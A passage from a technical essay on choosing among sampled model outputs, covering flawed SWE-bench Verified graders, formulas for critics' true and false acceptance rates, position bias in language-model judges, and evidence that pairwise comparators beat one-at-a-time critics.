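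Iyengar also collected the results of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, which together form a very large mixed pool. All of them failed the same 26 of the 500 tasks, and 67 tasks were each resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems. The 474 tasks that at least one system resolved include at least 78 of the 104 that GPT-5.4 nano failed in all sixteen attempts. Most of the tasks nano failed can therefore be solved, although some of the systems that resolved them probably used much stronger models.

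### When the grader is at fault

The 26 tasks that no system resolved may be very hard, or their tests may reject correct patches. A faulty grader can make even a good proposer appear unable to solve a problem. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct for each of 128 GSM8K problems. Only one problem never received an answer that was marked correct, and it was the one with a wrong answer key.

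The best evidence on SWE-bench Verified is the OpenAI audit described earlier, which found serious faults in about 82 of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had trouble with. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a specific detail of the original fix. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a patch that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't specify. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

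| Tasks on SWE-bench Verified | Number | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No passing patch from GPT-5.4 nano in 16 attempts | 104 | 20.8% |
| Seriously flawed, according to OpenAI's audit | about 82 | 16% |
| Resolved by none of 175 systems | 26 | 5.2% |

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers the group's own runs of the benchmark, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, or 25 to 50 tasks. OpenAI counted more flawed tasks, even though its count covers only tasks that were difficult for o3.

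Only 26 tasks are unresolved, so at least 56 of the 82 flawed ones had a passing patch from one of the 175 systems. A model can pass an unfair test by guessing the required name or by remembering it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added around version 4.1, which probably came from its training data. Contamination can therefore raise the ceiling on tasks where a faulty test would otherwise lower it.

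If all 104 of GPT-5.4 nano's failures are among the 138 audited tasks, at least 48 and at most about 82 of them involve flawed tasks, because the reviewers found serious faults in all but 56 of the audited tasks. That assumption is plausible, since both groups consist of tasks that capable models fail, but the true overlap could be smaller. Nano might also have failed many of the flawed tasks under fair tests.

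Graders can also accept answers they should reject. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks have flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. In two of these tasks, the patch has to handle Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the items passes on some runs and fails on others. With 250 attempts, a lucky pass becomes likely. But coverage was similar when the researchers removed the flaky tasks.

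Changing the benchmark may not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken as well.

A task on which every candidate fails has no effect on recovery, because it adds nothing to either the selector's gain or the oracle's, but it counts as a failure of generation even when the grading is faulty. If 60 of the 105 such tasks in the headline experiment failed because of faulty grading, generation would account for 78% of the remaining failures instead of 89%. A flawed task can lower recovery if one patch happens to satisfy an unfair test. Suppose all eight patches fix the Pylint problem but only one names its function `get_annotation`. The oracle gets credit for the task, but a selector given only the description and the patches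 has no good basis for choosing that one.

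## Critics that judge one candidate at a time

A critic needs eight judgments for a pool of eight candidates, far fewer than comparing every pair would take, but it judges each one without access to the others.

### How critics reach a verdict

Some critics are models trained to output a number. Montgomery and colleagues built one from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a single score. They collected solutions to 32,000 maths problems from ten different models, graded them by final answer, and dropped every problem on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained the critic to score each correct solution above the wrong solutions to the same problem. The critic processes each solution once and generates no text, so scoring 32 solutions to an AIME problem took only 2% of the compute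 used to generate them.

Other critics, which *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies as generative verifiers, reason step by step about a candidate before giving a yes or no. The reasoning lets the critic redo a calculation or trace a program, but it can take as much compute as solving the problem. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter critic of this kind, needed over 50% more compute to check the 32 AIME solutions once than the proposer needed to write them. That is about 76 times the compute used by the small scorer, although much of the difference comes from Heimdall having about 20 times as many parameters.

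A general-purpose model can also produce a graded score without additional training. The user asks it to rate the candidate, then reads the probability it assigns to each possible rating instead of only the rating it outputs.

The simplest critic to analyse accepts or rejects each candidate. A cutoff turns any score into such a decision.

### What wrong acceptances cost

On a given problem, two probabilities describe a critic that judges one candidate at a time. The true acceptance rate, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the success probability of a selector that submits one of the accepted candidates at random and fails if the critic accepts none.

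With solve rate q, a candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tq. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − q). The critic therefore accepts a candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − q), and a fraction a/s of the candidates it accepts are correct. The chance that it accepts at least one of k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Multiplying is valid because the candidates are independent. An accepted candidate has the same chance of being correct however many others the critic accepted.

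If 30% of a problem's candidates are correct (q = 0.3) and a critic accepts 90% of those, then 27% of all candidates are both correct and accepted (a = 0.27). A critic that also accepts 20% of wrong candidates accepts 41% of candidates overall (s = 0.41), and about 66% of the accepted ones are correct (a/s). Cutting the share of wrong candidates it accepts to 2% lowers s to 0.284 and raises a/s to about 95%.

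| Candidates | Success, f = 0.2 | Success, f = 0.02 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 57.9% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 88.5% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 65.8% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| No limit | 65.9% | 95.1% | 100% |

With eight candidates, the first critic recovers 54% of the gap and the second recovers 91%. Another eight candidates add less than one point for the first critic, which is already close to its precision ceiling, a/s. A pool of eight almost always contains a candidate that this critic accepts, but a third of the candidates it accepts are wrong.

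The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. A solve rate of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 that a candidate is correct, and acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f. For the stricter critic, t/f is 45. That is high enough at q = 0.3, but at q = 0.05 the same critic has a ceiling of only 70%, and the more lenient critic has a ceiling of 19%. Extra samples raise the oracle score most on hard problems, so even if t and f stay the same, a critic is least reliable on the problems where good selection would help most.

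Real judges can be much more lenient than either critic in the table. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A judge chosen at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A critic with those rates would have a ceiling of 44% on a problem with q = 0.3.

Such averages hide differences between problems. In the same study, a critic of software patches was more lenient on easy tasks. Giving each task its own acceptance rates cut the error in predicted success from 5.4 points to 2.7. The false acceptance rate also depends on the proposer. When Iyengar treated the original HumanEval tests as a critic and a more thorough test suite as the truth, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had also found earlier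 that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

Trained scorers tend to pass wrong answers from a stronger proposer more often, at least partly because of where the cutoff is set. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 scorers passed wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When the cutoff was adjusted for each proposer so that 90% of correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. Someone who upgrades the proposer should therefore reset the cutoff, which is impossible with a fixed set of tests.

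### What wrong rejections cost

In the first row of the table, the critic lowers the success rate. With one candidate, the formula reduces to success = tq, which can't exceed q. The critic can't replace the candidate, only reject it, and each correct candidate it rejects is a lost success.

Iyengar measured this loss on 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A single run of a 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 32.5% of them. When the agent submitted its patch only if a critic gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct, the rate fell to 25.1%, so the critic rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. The study counts submitting nothing as a failure, so withholding a broken patch doesn't improve the score. A user who would rather have no patch than a broken one might still prefer the filtered agent.

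Sampling more candidates makes wrong rejections less serious, because another correct candidate may pass, but it doesn't help with wrong acceptances in the same way. The ceiling depends only on q and the ratio t/f, so a critic with t = 0.45 and f = 0.01 has the same ceiling as one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02. However, the first critic needs many more candidates to get close to it. At q = 0.3 and k = 8, its success rate is 67%, compared with 88.5% for the second.

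The best cutoff therefore gets stricter as the pool grows. On the software tasks, Iyengar's method for choosing cutoffs used no critic for one run, a lenient cutoff for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

Wrong rejections are also a reason for the lenient gate in the GPT-5.4 nano experiment. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove their main selection theorem for a critic that never rejects a correct candidate, then relax this assumption for a gate that removes a candidate after a single rejection in m calls. Wrong rejections add at most m(1 − t) to the probability of failure, or 50 percentage points for t = 0.9 and five calls. A gate that requires only one acceptance avoids most of this loss and leaves the comparators to choose among the candidates that pass.

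### Damaging a perfect critic on purpose

The formula covers one problem at a time. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of critic errors across a set of problems. The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. The critic checked answers against the answer key, and Hou then flipped fixed shares of its verdicts at random. Flipping 10% makes t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

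| Selector, 32 candidates | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect critic | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Critic that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 0% |
| No selection | 20.9% | 0% |

A critic that is right 90% of the time loses 43% of the available gain. Most of the loss probably comes from questions with few correct candidates. If only one of the 32 candidates is correct, a perfect critic always finds it. A critic with 10% of its verdicts flipped also accepts about three of the 31 wrong candidates, so a random choice among the accepted ones is correct only about 27% of the time. With 30% flipped, this falls to 7%. If every question had the average solve rate of 20.9%, the formula would predict 70% accuracy at a 10% flip rate.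 The actual accuracy is lower because solve rates vary so much between questions.

The critic that checks only whether an answer has the required format makes a different kind of mistake. It measures format accurately, but format barely predicts whether the answer is correct.

Hou also used the damaged critics to train the model by reinforcement learning, and flipping 10% of the verdicts did no measurable harm there. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, whereas a selector picks one candidate per question using 32 verdicts. Even for selection, random flips are in one respect a mild test, because real critics tend to accept wrong answers that look right, and the proposer may repeat the same convincing mistake.

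### Submitting the top-scored candidate

A critic that gives scores allows the more selective rule of submitting the candidate with the highest score. Precision at the very top of the score range then matters more than average precision among accepted candidates.

Two invented critics, A and B, rate each candidate high, middle or low on a problem with q = 0.3. The table shows how all the candidates divide up.

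| Score | Correct | Wrong, critic A | Wrong, critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 1% | 10% |
| Middle | 12% | 13% | 4% |
| Low | 3% | 56% | 56% |

If middle and high scores both count as acceptance, critics A and B are identical, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates in a pool of eight then succeeds 65% of the time. Submitting the top-scored candidate instead, with ties broken at random, succeeds 82% of the time with A but 60% with B, so using B's finer scores is worse than ignoring them. As the pool grows, the top score is almost always high, so success approaches the precision of the high scores, which is 15/16 (94%) for A and 15/25 (60%) for B.

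With only two candidates, the same critics give 47% and 44%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this is a general problem. Moving a critic's cutoff from lenient to strict changes both t and f, and plotting t against f gives its ROC curve. Accuracy with few samples depends mainly on the lenient end of the curve, or how well the critic discards the worst candidates. Accuracy with many samples depends on the strict end. If the curve starts at the origin with slope S, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches

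Sq / (Sq + 1 − q)

This is the precision ceiling with the slope S in place of t/f. S is 35 for critic A and 3.5 for critic B, which gives the same ceilings of 94% and 60%.

The two ends of the curve can be related in almost any way, so accuracy in small pools doesn't determine accuracy in large ones. Dorner and colleagues show that even when a critic's curve is concave and its accuracy is still rising, the same early results are compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfection. They observed a mild case of this on a GSM8K question, where critics performed about equally with few samples and then diverged. They also analysed drawing candidates one at a time and stopping at the first whose score clears a cutoff. This method approaches the same limit as top-score selection and, under weak assumptions, is more accurate for the same average number of samples, but it is hard to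 run in parallel.

Montgomery and colleagues tested their trained scorer, which is imperfect at the top end of its scores, on pools of 32 answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. The questions came from two years of AIME, LiveBench Math (another set of maths problems) and GPQA.

| Benchmark | Single sample | Majority vote | Top score | Vote weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% |
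| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

On all three maths benchmarks, submitting the top-scored answer does worse than a plain majority vote, probably because a single wrong solution can win if the critic overrates it. Cobbe and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their verifier did worse with large pools of candidates.

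The last column shows a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer and submits the answer with the largest total. A single overrated solution can no longer win by itself. The weighted vote beats the plain vote on every benchmark, so the critic is useful as a correction to the vote rather than as a replacement for it. For patches, weighted voting has the same grouping problem as plain voting.

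A critic can also learn to score each candidate using information from the others. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that scores each answer using the proposer's internal representations of all the answers and the share of answers that agree. On difficult maths benchmarks, it selected from 64 candidates up to 6% more accurately than strong baselines. Scoring 16 candidates took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a model that reads all the solutions and writes out its choice.

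### When quality is a matter of degree

In some tasks, candidates differ by degree rather than being simply correct or wrong. For example, one program may run faster than another or pass more of the tests. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) analyse this case in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. They assume that true quality G and the critic's score P are jointly normal with correlation rho, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

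Quality can then be split into a part that the score captures and a part that it misses:

G = rho × P + √(1 − rho²) × Z

Z is noise independent of all the scores. The selector uses only the scores, so the noise in the candidate it picks still averages zero, and the expected quality of the submission is rho times the expected highest score. An oracle would get the expected highest quality, which equals the expected highest score. The critic therefore achieves exactly a fraction rho of the oracle's gain, for any k. With eight candidates, the oracle gains 1.42 standard deviations over a random pick, and a critic with rho = 0.5 gains 0.71.

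Extra candidates can make up for a poor critic, but it takes many of them. For large pools, a critic needs about k^(1/rho²) candidates to match an oracle choosing from k, or k⁴ when rho = 0.5. This formula overestimates the number needed for small pools. At rho = 0.5, a critic needs five candidates rather than 16 to match an oracle choosing from two, and about 31 rather than 256 to match an oracle choosing from four.

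The rule fails on less tidy data. In an artificial programming task, Reddy M and Karmakar found that a critic with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect critic's value with 4,096 candidates, while real language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 with 32 candidates. Correlation measures agreement over the whole range of quality, but selection depends mostly on the top of that range. When they replaced correlation with a rank-based measure and used the actual distribution of quality, they predicted the results for the language-model judges with a median error of 4%.

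The normal model also can't produce a decline, because expected quality always rises with k when rho is positive. But quality did decline in a smaller version of the programming task, where the critic looked only at which operations a program contained. The quality of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, barely above the 0.08 of a random program. A critic that executed the programs reached 0.83. The larger pools contained more programs that happened to have the surface features the weak critic favoured.

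### Combining weak critics

Combining critics should help if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that merges the outputs of many imperfect judges and trained scorers into one score per candidate. On a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with an 8-billion-parameter proposer, the fitted accuracy curves level off at about 84% for Weaver and 72% for majority vote, with coverage at 99%. Coverage is a loose upper bound here because a model that guesses among a few options will eventually pick the right one.

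Iyengar tested the Weaver score on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% of the time with four candidates and 93% with 64. Choosing among answers that the language-model judges accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, filtering with a single judge call per answer did better than the Weaver score, with 46% to 49% correct compared with about 43%.

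Combining critics therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest scores are reliable. On MATH-500, the combined score behaves like critic A in the invented example, but on GPQA it is closer to critic B, with too many wrong answers among its highest scores. A user can't tell from the score alone which case applies, so they need to test it on some problems with known answers from the intended domain before relying on it.

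### Reading a finer score

Critics that rate candidates on a short scale often give several the same top score, so the selector has no basis for choosing among them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes these ties less common by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model already computes for them. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely rating. Suppose it gives one candidate a 90% chance of deserving a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another candidate 60% and 40%. It reports 5 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6.

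The method scores each agent run on a 20-point scale and averages the results over eight repeated evaluations and three criteria: whether the agent met the requirements, whether the output is correct, and whether the logs show errors. In tests on pairs of agent runs, one successful and one failed, the method ranked the successful run higher 75.2% to 76.4% of the time with a single criterion and 78.3% with all three.

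Two runs of a database task show what the finer score adds. The agents had to speed up a slow query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The failed agent stopped waiting and compared against an altered copy of the database. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge on a five-point scale scored the successful run higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times, which would give about 56 correct choices with random tie-breaking. Using the probabilities on the same five-point scale improved this to 69, and the 20-point scale improved it to 77. However, the 20-point scale also scored the failed run higher 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

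The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. For these, Kwok and colleagues have the commercial model write an analysis, then take the probabilities from a second model that reads it. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis, accuracy on pairs was 80.1%, up from 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own ratings.

The full system recovers a modest share of the oracle gap. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose from three patches per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, the oracle reached 84.4%, and the selector scored 78.2%, recovering 25% of the gap. Always submitting the Claude Opus 4.5 patch would have scored 76.8%, so selection added only 1.4 points to the best single model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, selecting from five GPT-5.5 runs raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%. The oracle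 scored 92.1%, so the selector recovered 38% of the gap.

Both figures are well below the roughly three quarters that Sunkaraneni and colleagues recovered with GPT-5.4 nano, but the pools differ too much for a direct comparison. The judge in both experiments was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than the models whose work it judged, and mistakes by strong proposers may be harder for it to detect. The figures also don't measure what a pure critic would recover, because the system is partly a comparator. The prompt presents two candidates together and asks for a score for each, and a tournament then picks the winner.

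## Comparators that judge two candidates together

A selector only has to identify the best candidate. A critic does something harder, because it rates each candidate separately and must apply the same standard every time. A comparator sees two candidates together, so it needs no common scale. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), scoring takes little compute and runs easily in parallel but requires a calibrated judge, while comparing avoids calibration but takes more calls.

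Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, support this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Each candidate has a hidden quality u, and A beats B with probability

e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

Adding 5 to every candidate's quality leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't measure how good the candidates are in absolute terms, but a selector needs only their relative quality. A critic's score can still have an absolute meaning. A patch either passes the hidden tests or fails them, and a good enough critic could output the probability that it passes.

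Critics' scores often depend more on the question than on the answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-rated answer recovered 21% of the gap between a random answer and the best one. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts whose four answers were all good or all bad, and that agreement doesn't help a selector choose among them.

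Comparing two answers also draws a judge's attention to where they differ. One bug in Singh and colleagues' experiments made the plotting library Matplotlib crash on empty text. Two patches added the same check, `if curr_stream:`, before the line that caused the crash. One patch indented that line so that it ran only if the check passed, but the other left it unindented, which is an error in Python. A critic rating the patches separately chose the broken one, while a comparator chose the one that worked. The indentation is easy to miss in a single patch, but it is the main difference between the two.

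### One comparison, step by step

In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software experiments, the comparator receives the first 2,000 characters of the bug report and the first 8,000 of each patch. It first writes a one-sentence hypothesis about the failure, using only the bug report. It then lists what patches A and B change, and decides whether each would plausibly fix the failure and whether each alters behaviour on unrelated inputs. Finally, it outputs A, B or a tie, with a confidence from 1 to 5.

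If only one patch fits the hypothesis, the comparator chooses it. If both fit, it chooses the one with fewer side effects. It declares a tie if neither fits or if the two patches do the same thing. The prompt also includes a warning against choosing a patch because it is longer or looks more thorough.

The invented `kernS` patches show how these rules work. The hypothesis would be that the function reads `kern` before assigning it. Patch A moves the faulty line to run later, and patch B sets `kern` to an empty string at the start. Both plausibly stop the error, but B also makes a later check true for every input, so A wins. A patch that catches the error and returns nothing would lose to A at an earlier step, because the function should return an algebraic expression. Two patches that move the line in the same way would tie.

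### Position bias

A language model's verdict can depend on which candidate comes first in the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports how often three judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the two answers in each of 1,120 pairs were swapped. The rate was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

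Newer judges also have position bias, and often favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which covers comparisons of text summaries, the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for the second summary.

The direction of position bias can also depend on which model wrote the candidates. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used GPT-5-mini to compare solutions to problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). It preferred the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written both, and 68% of the time when the much smaller Qwen3-8B had. A fixed correction for one judge would therefore not work. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement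 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, as patches from the same proposer often are.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues count a patch as the winner only if the comparator picks it both when it is shown first and when it is shown second. Any other outcome is a tie, so a comparator that always picks the second patch never produces a win.

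Counting a win only when the comparator picks the same patch in both orders makes wins more reliable, but it doesn't make the comparator more accurate overall. Suppose a comparator that must name a winner picks the correct patch 50% of the time when it comes first and 80% when it comes second. With a random order, it is right 65% of the time. With both orders and independent errors, the correct patch wins 40% of the time, the wrong patch wins 10%, and the rest are ties. The comparator is now right on 80% of the decided pairs, but counting each tie as half a success gives 65% again. The two overall accuracies are always equal when the comparator must name a winner, because a pair scores 1, ½ or 0 when two, one or neither of its judgments is right, and that score is the average of the two judgments.

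Critics can also have order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of items in a scoring rubric changed the top-rated candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### The comparator edge

The comparator edge, σ, measures how much better than a coin flip a comparator is on pairs with one correct and one wrong candidate. If a is its accuracy on the pairs it decides, and ties count half, then its overall accuracy is

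(1 − tie rate) × a + ½ × tie rate = ½ + σ

which gives

σ = (1 − tie rate) × (a − ½)

The edge is 0 for random guessing and 0.5 for a perfect comparator. Breaking ties at random doesn't change it, because a random guess is right half the time. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiments on MATH, the comparator tied on 15% of pairs and was right on 98% of the rest, which gives an edge of 0.40.

| Benchmark | Tie rate | Accuracy on decided pairs | Edge | Recovery |
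|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, levels 4 and 5 | 15% | 98% | 0.40 | 85% |
| GSM-Plus | 18% | 97% | 0.38 | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35% | 78% | 0.18 | 46% |

More ties and more mistakes both make the edge lower on LiveCodeBench than on MATH, but the mistakes matter more. Replacing only the LiveCodeBench accuracy with the MATH value would raise the edge to 0.31, while replacing only the tie rate would raise it to 0.24.

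Recovery rises with the edge in this table, but three rows can't establish a general relationship, and the proposers, pool sizes and judges also differ. The LiveCodeBench judge has 35 billion parameters and the mathematics judge has 1.7 billion, so the lower edge on LiveCodeBench doesn't come from using a smaller judge.

A critic can be compared directly with a comparator by using its verdicts to decide pairs. The selector picks whichever candidate the critic accepts, and calls a tie if the critic accepts both or neither. With true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f, the edge is (t − f)/2. The critics' rates in the same experiments give edges of about 0.32 on MATH, 0.31 on GSM-Plus and 0.21 on LiveCodeBench. The comparator is clearly better on mathematics, but on programming it is no better than a critic used this way. The comparison is approximate, because a critic's false acceptance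 rate includes wrong candidates from pools with no correct one, and those pools contain no correct-wrong pairs.

### Larger pools on GSM-Plus

The GSM-Plus experiment with different pool sizes, mentioned earlier, also tests whether the comparator's advantage over a critic lasts as the pool grows. Sunkaraneni and colleagues selected from the saved pools of eight answers and from subsets of two and four, averaging over the subsets of each size, so the proposer, judge and problems stayed the same. A single sample scores 49.1%.

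| Candidates | Oracle | Majority vote | Critic | Comparator | Critic recovery | Comparator recovery | Critic ties for top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 49.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 54% | 77% | 56% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 66.9% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 40% | 77% | 93% |

The comparator recovers a steady share of the oracle gap, with a 95% interval of 73% to 81% for the full pool, while the critic's share falls from 54% to 40%. Going from four candidates to eight adds 5.8 points to the comparator's accuracy but only 1.6 to the critic's, which leaves the critic less accurate than a majority vote.

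This can happen even if the critic's judgment doesn't get worse. The critic accepts 96% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones, so a larger pool usually contains several answers tied for the top score, some of them wrong. With eight candidates, this happens on 93% of problems. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.3, those acceptance rates imply a precision ceiling of 54%.

However, the comparator made more judgments, since a pool of eight candidates has 28 pairs. The critic also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and a graded score might have separated more of the tied answers.

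### The same model with a ten-point scale

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the model that wrote the candidates also judged them. As a critic, it rated each candidate from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated candidate won. As a comparator, it saw two candidates together and rated both on the same scale. An algorithm chose which pairs to compare, so the model didn't have to compare every pair.

With 16 candidates per problem on CodeContests, comparing candidates in pairs raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 66.1% to 73.3%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39.4% to 46.1%. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the gains were 8.6 and 4.3 points, respectively.

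The comparator used up to three judging calls per candidate and the critic used one, so the team also tested them with equal total calls. With 64 calls for generation and judging combined, the critic generated and rated 32 candidates, while the comparator generated 16 and used the other 48 calls for judging. The Qwen model still did better as a comparator, averaging about 33% on the programming benchmarks as a critic and 45% as a comparator.

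Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and judged them using only the bug report and the code changes.

| Selection rule | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First patch | 79 | 26.3% |
| Highest rating, one patch at a time | 85 | 28.3% |
| Comparison of pairs | 100 | 33.3% |

The critic's gain of six tasks over the first patch could easily be chance. The comparator's gain of 21 is more convincing.

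One LiveCodeBench problem shows why the ratings were of so little use. The task was to determine whether a string contains a run of exactly k identical characters. Of the 16 programs, 14 were correct. The critic gave 15 of the 16 a rating of 10, including a faulty program that checked the last character inside the run instead of the first one after it. The selector broke the tie by choosing the earliest program, which was this faulty one. The comparator placed both wrong programs last.

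On another problem, only four of the 16 programs were correct, but the critic gave 12 programs a 10, including nine that were wrong. The program selected by its ratings gave the right outputs but was too slow for large inputs.

The comparator also made mistakes. On one problem, all 16 programs received a 10, and the tie-break happened to choose the first, which was the only correct one. The comparator ranked it last. On a Django task, the critic chose a short patch that worked, while the comparator chose a longer one that broke something else. Singh and colleagues' prompt asks for the "more robust and fault-tolerant" candidate when both appear correct, which may favour elaborate patches. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' preference for small patches risks choosing ones that fix too little. A minimal patch would fail on the SymPy task whose description mentions one bug but whose tests cover three.

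### Are ties the real problem?

A comparator might outperform a critic only because the critic's scores are too coarse to reflect differences it can detect between the candidates.

Landesberg's results support much of this objection. GPT-5 could choose any rating from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same rating 67% of the time. Landesberg also compared these ratings with GPT-5's direct choices between the same two answers on 7,000 pairs.

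| Method | Ties | Agreement with reference on decided pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

If the answer with the higher reference score counts as correct, the edges are about 0.10 for separate ratings and 0.30 for comparison. If separate ratings tied only 3.9% of the time and were just as accurate on decided pairs, their edge would be 0.24. Fewer ties account for about 70% of the comparator's advantage, assuming the newly decided pairs are no harder than the others. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which makes both methods look better. Landesberg also cautions that the gains did not always carry over to choosing among four answers.

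Breaking a tie helps only if the comparator picks the better answer more often than chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes questions on which two answers received nearly identical ratings, but repeated comparisons produced different winners. Such verdicts are mostly noise. In Landesberg's data, however, direct comparison chose the better answer 78.5% of the time on pairs where the ratings tied but the reference scores differed.

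A longer rating scale may not be enough. GPT-5 left most of the 101 available ratings unused, and Singh and colleagues' critic gave most programs 10 out of 10. Kwok and colleagues had more success with the probability-averaged ratings described earlier, which keep information that the single most likely rating leaves out. In one test, accuracy on pairs rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the scale became finer.

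In some of Singh and colleagues' examples, the critic scored a wrong program above a correct one rather than tying them. On one problem, it gave the only correct program an 8 and a wrong one a 10. On another, it gave the two correct programs a 4 and a 3, and a wrong one a 6. A finer scale would not necessarily reverse those rankings, but the comparator chose a correct program both times. The objection therefore seems right about most of the gap between comparators and yes-or-no critics, but not all of it. A better test would run a comparator and a critic with probability-averaged scores on the same pools with the same budget.

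### Splitting a comparison into aspects

Asking which of two solutions is better doesn't specify the criteria for comparing them. Guan and Du use five judges, each of which compares the solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or calculation mistakes. Each judge compares the pair in both orders, and the solution with more votes wins. Winners advance through a knockout tournament until one solution is left.

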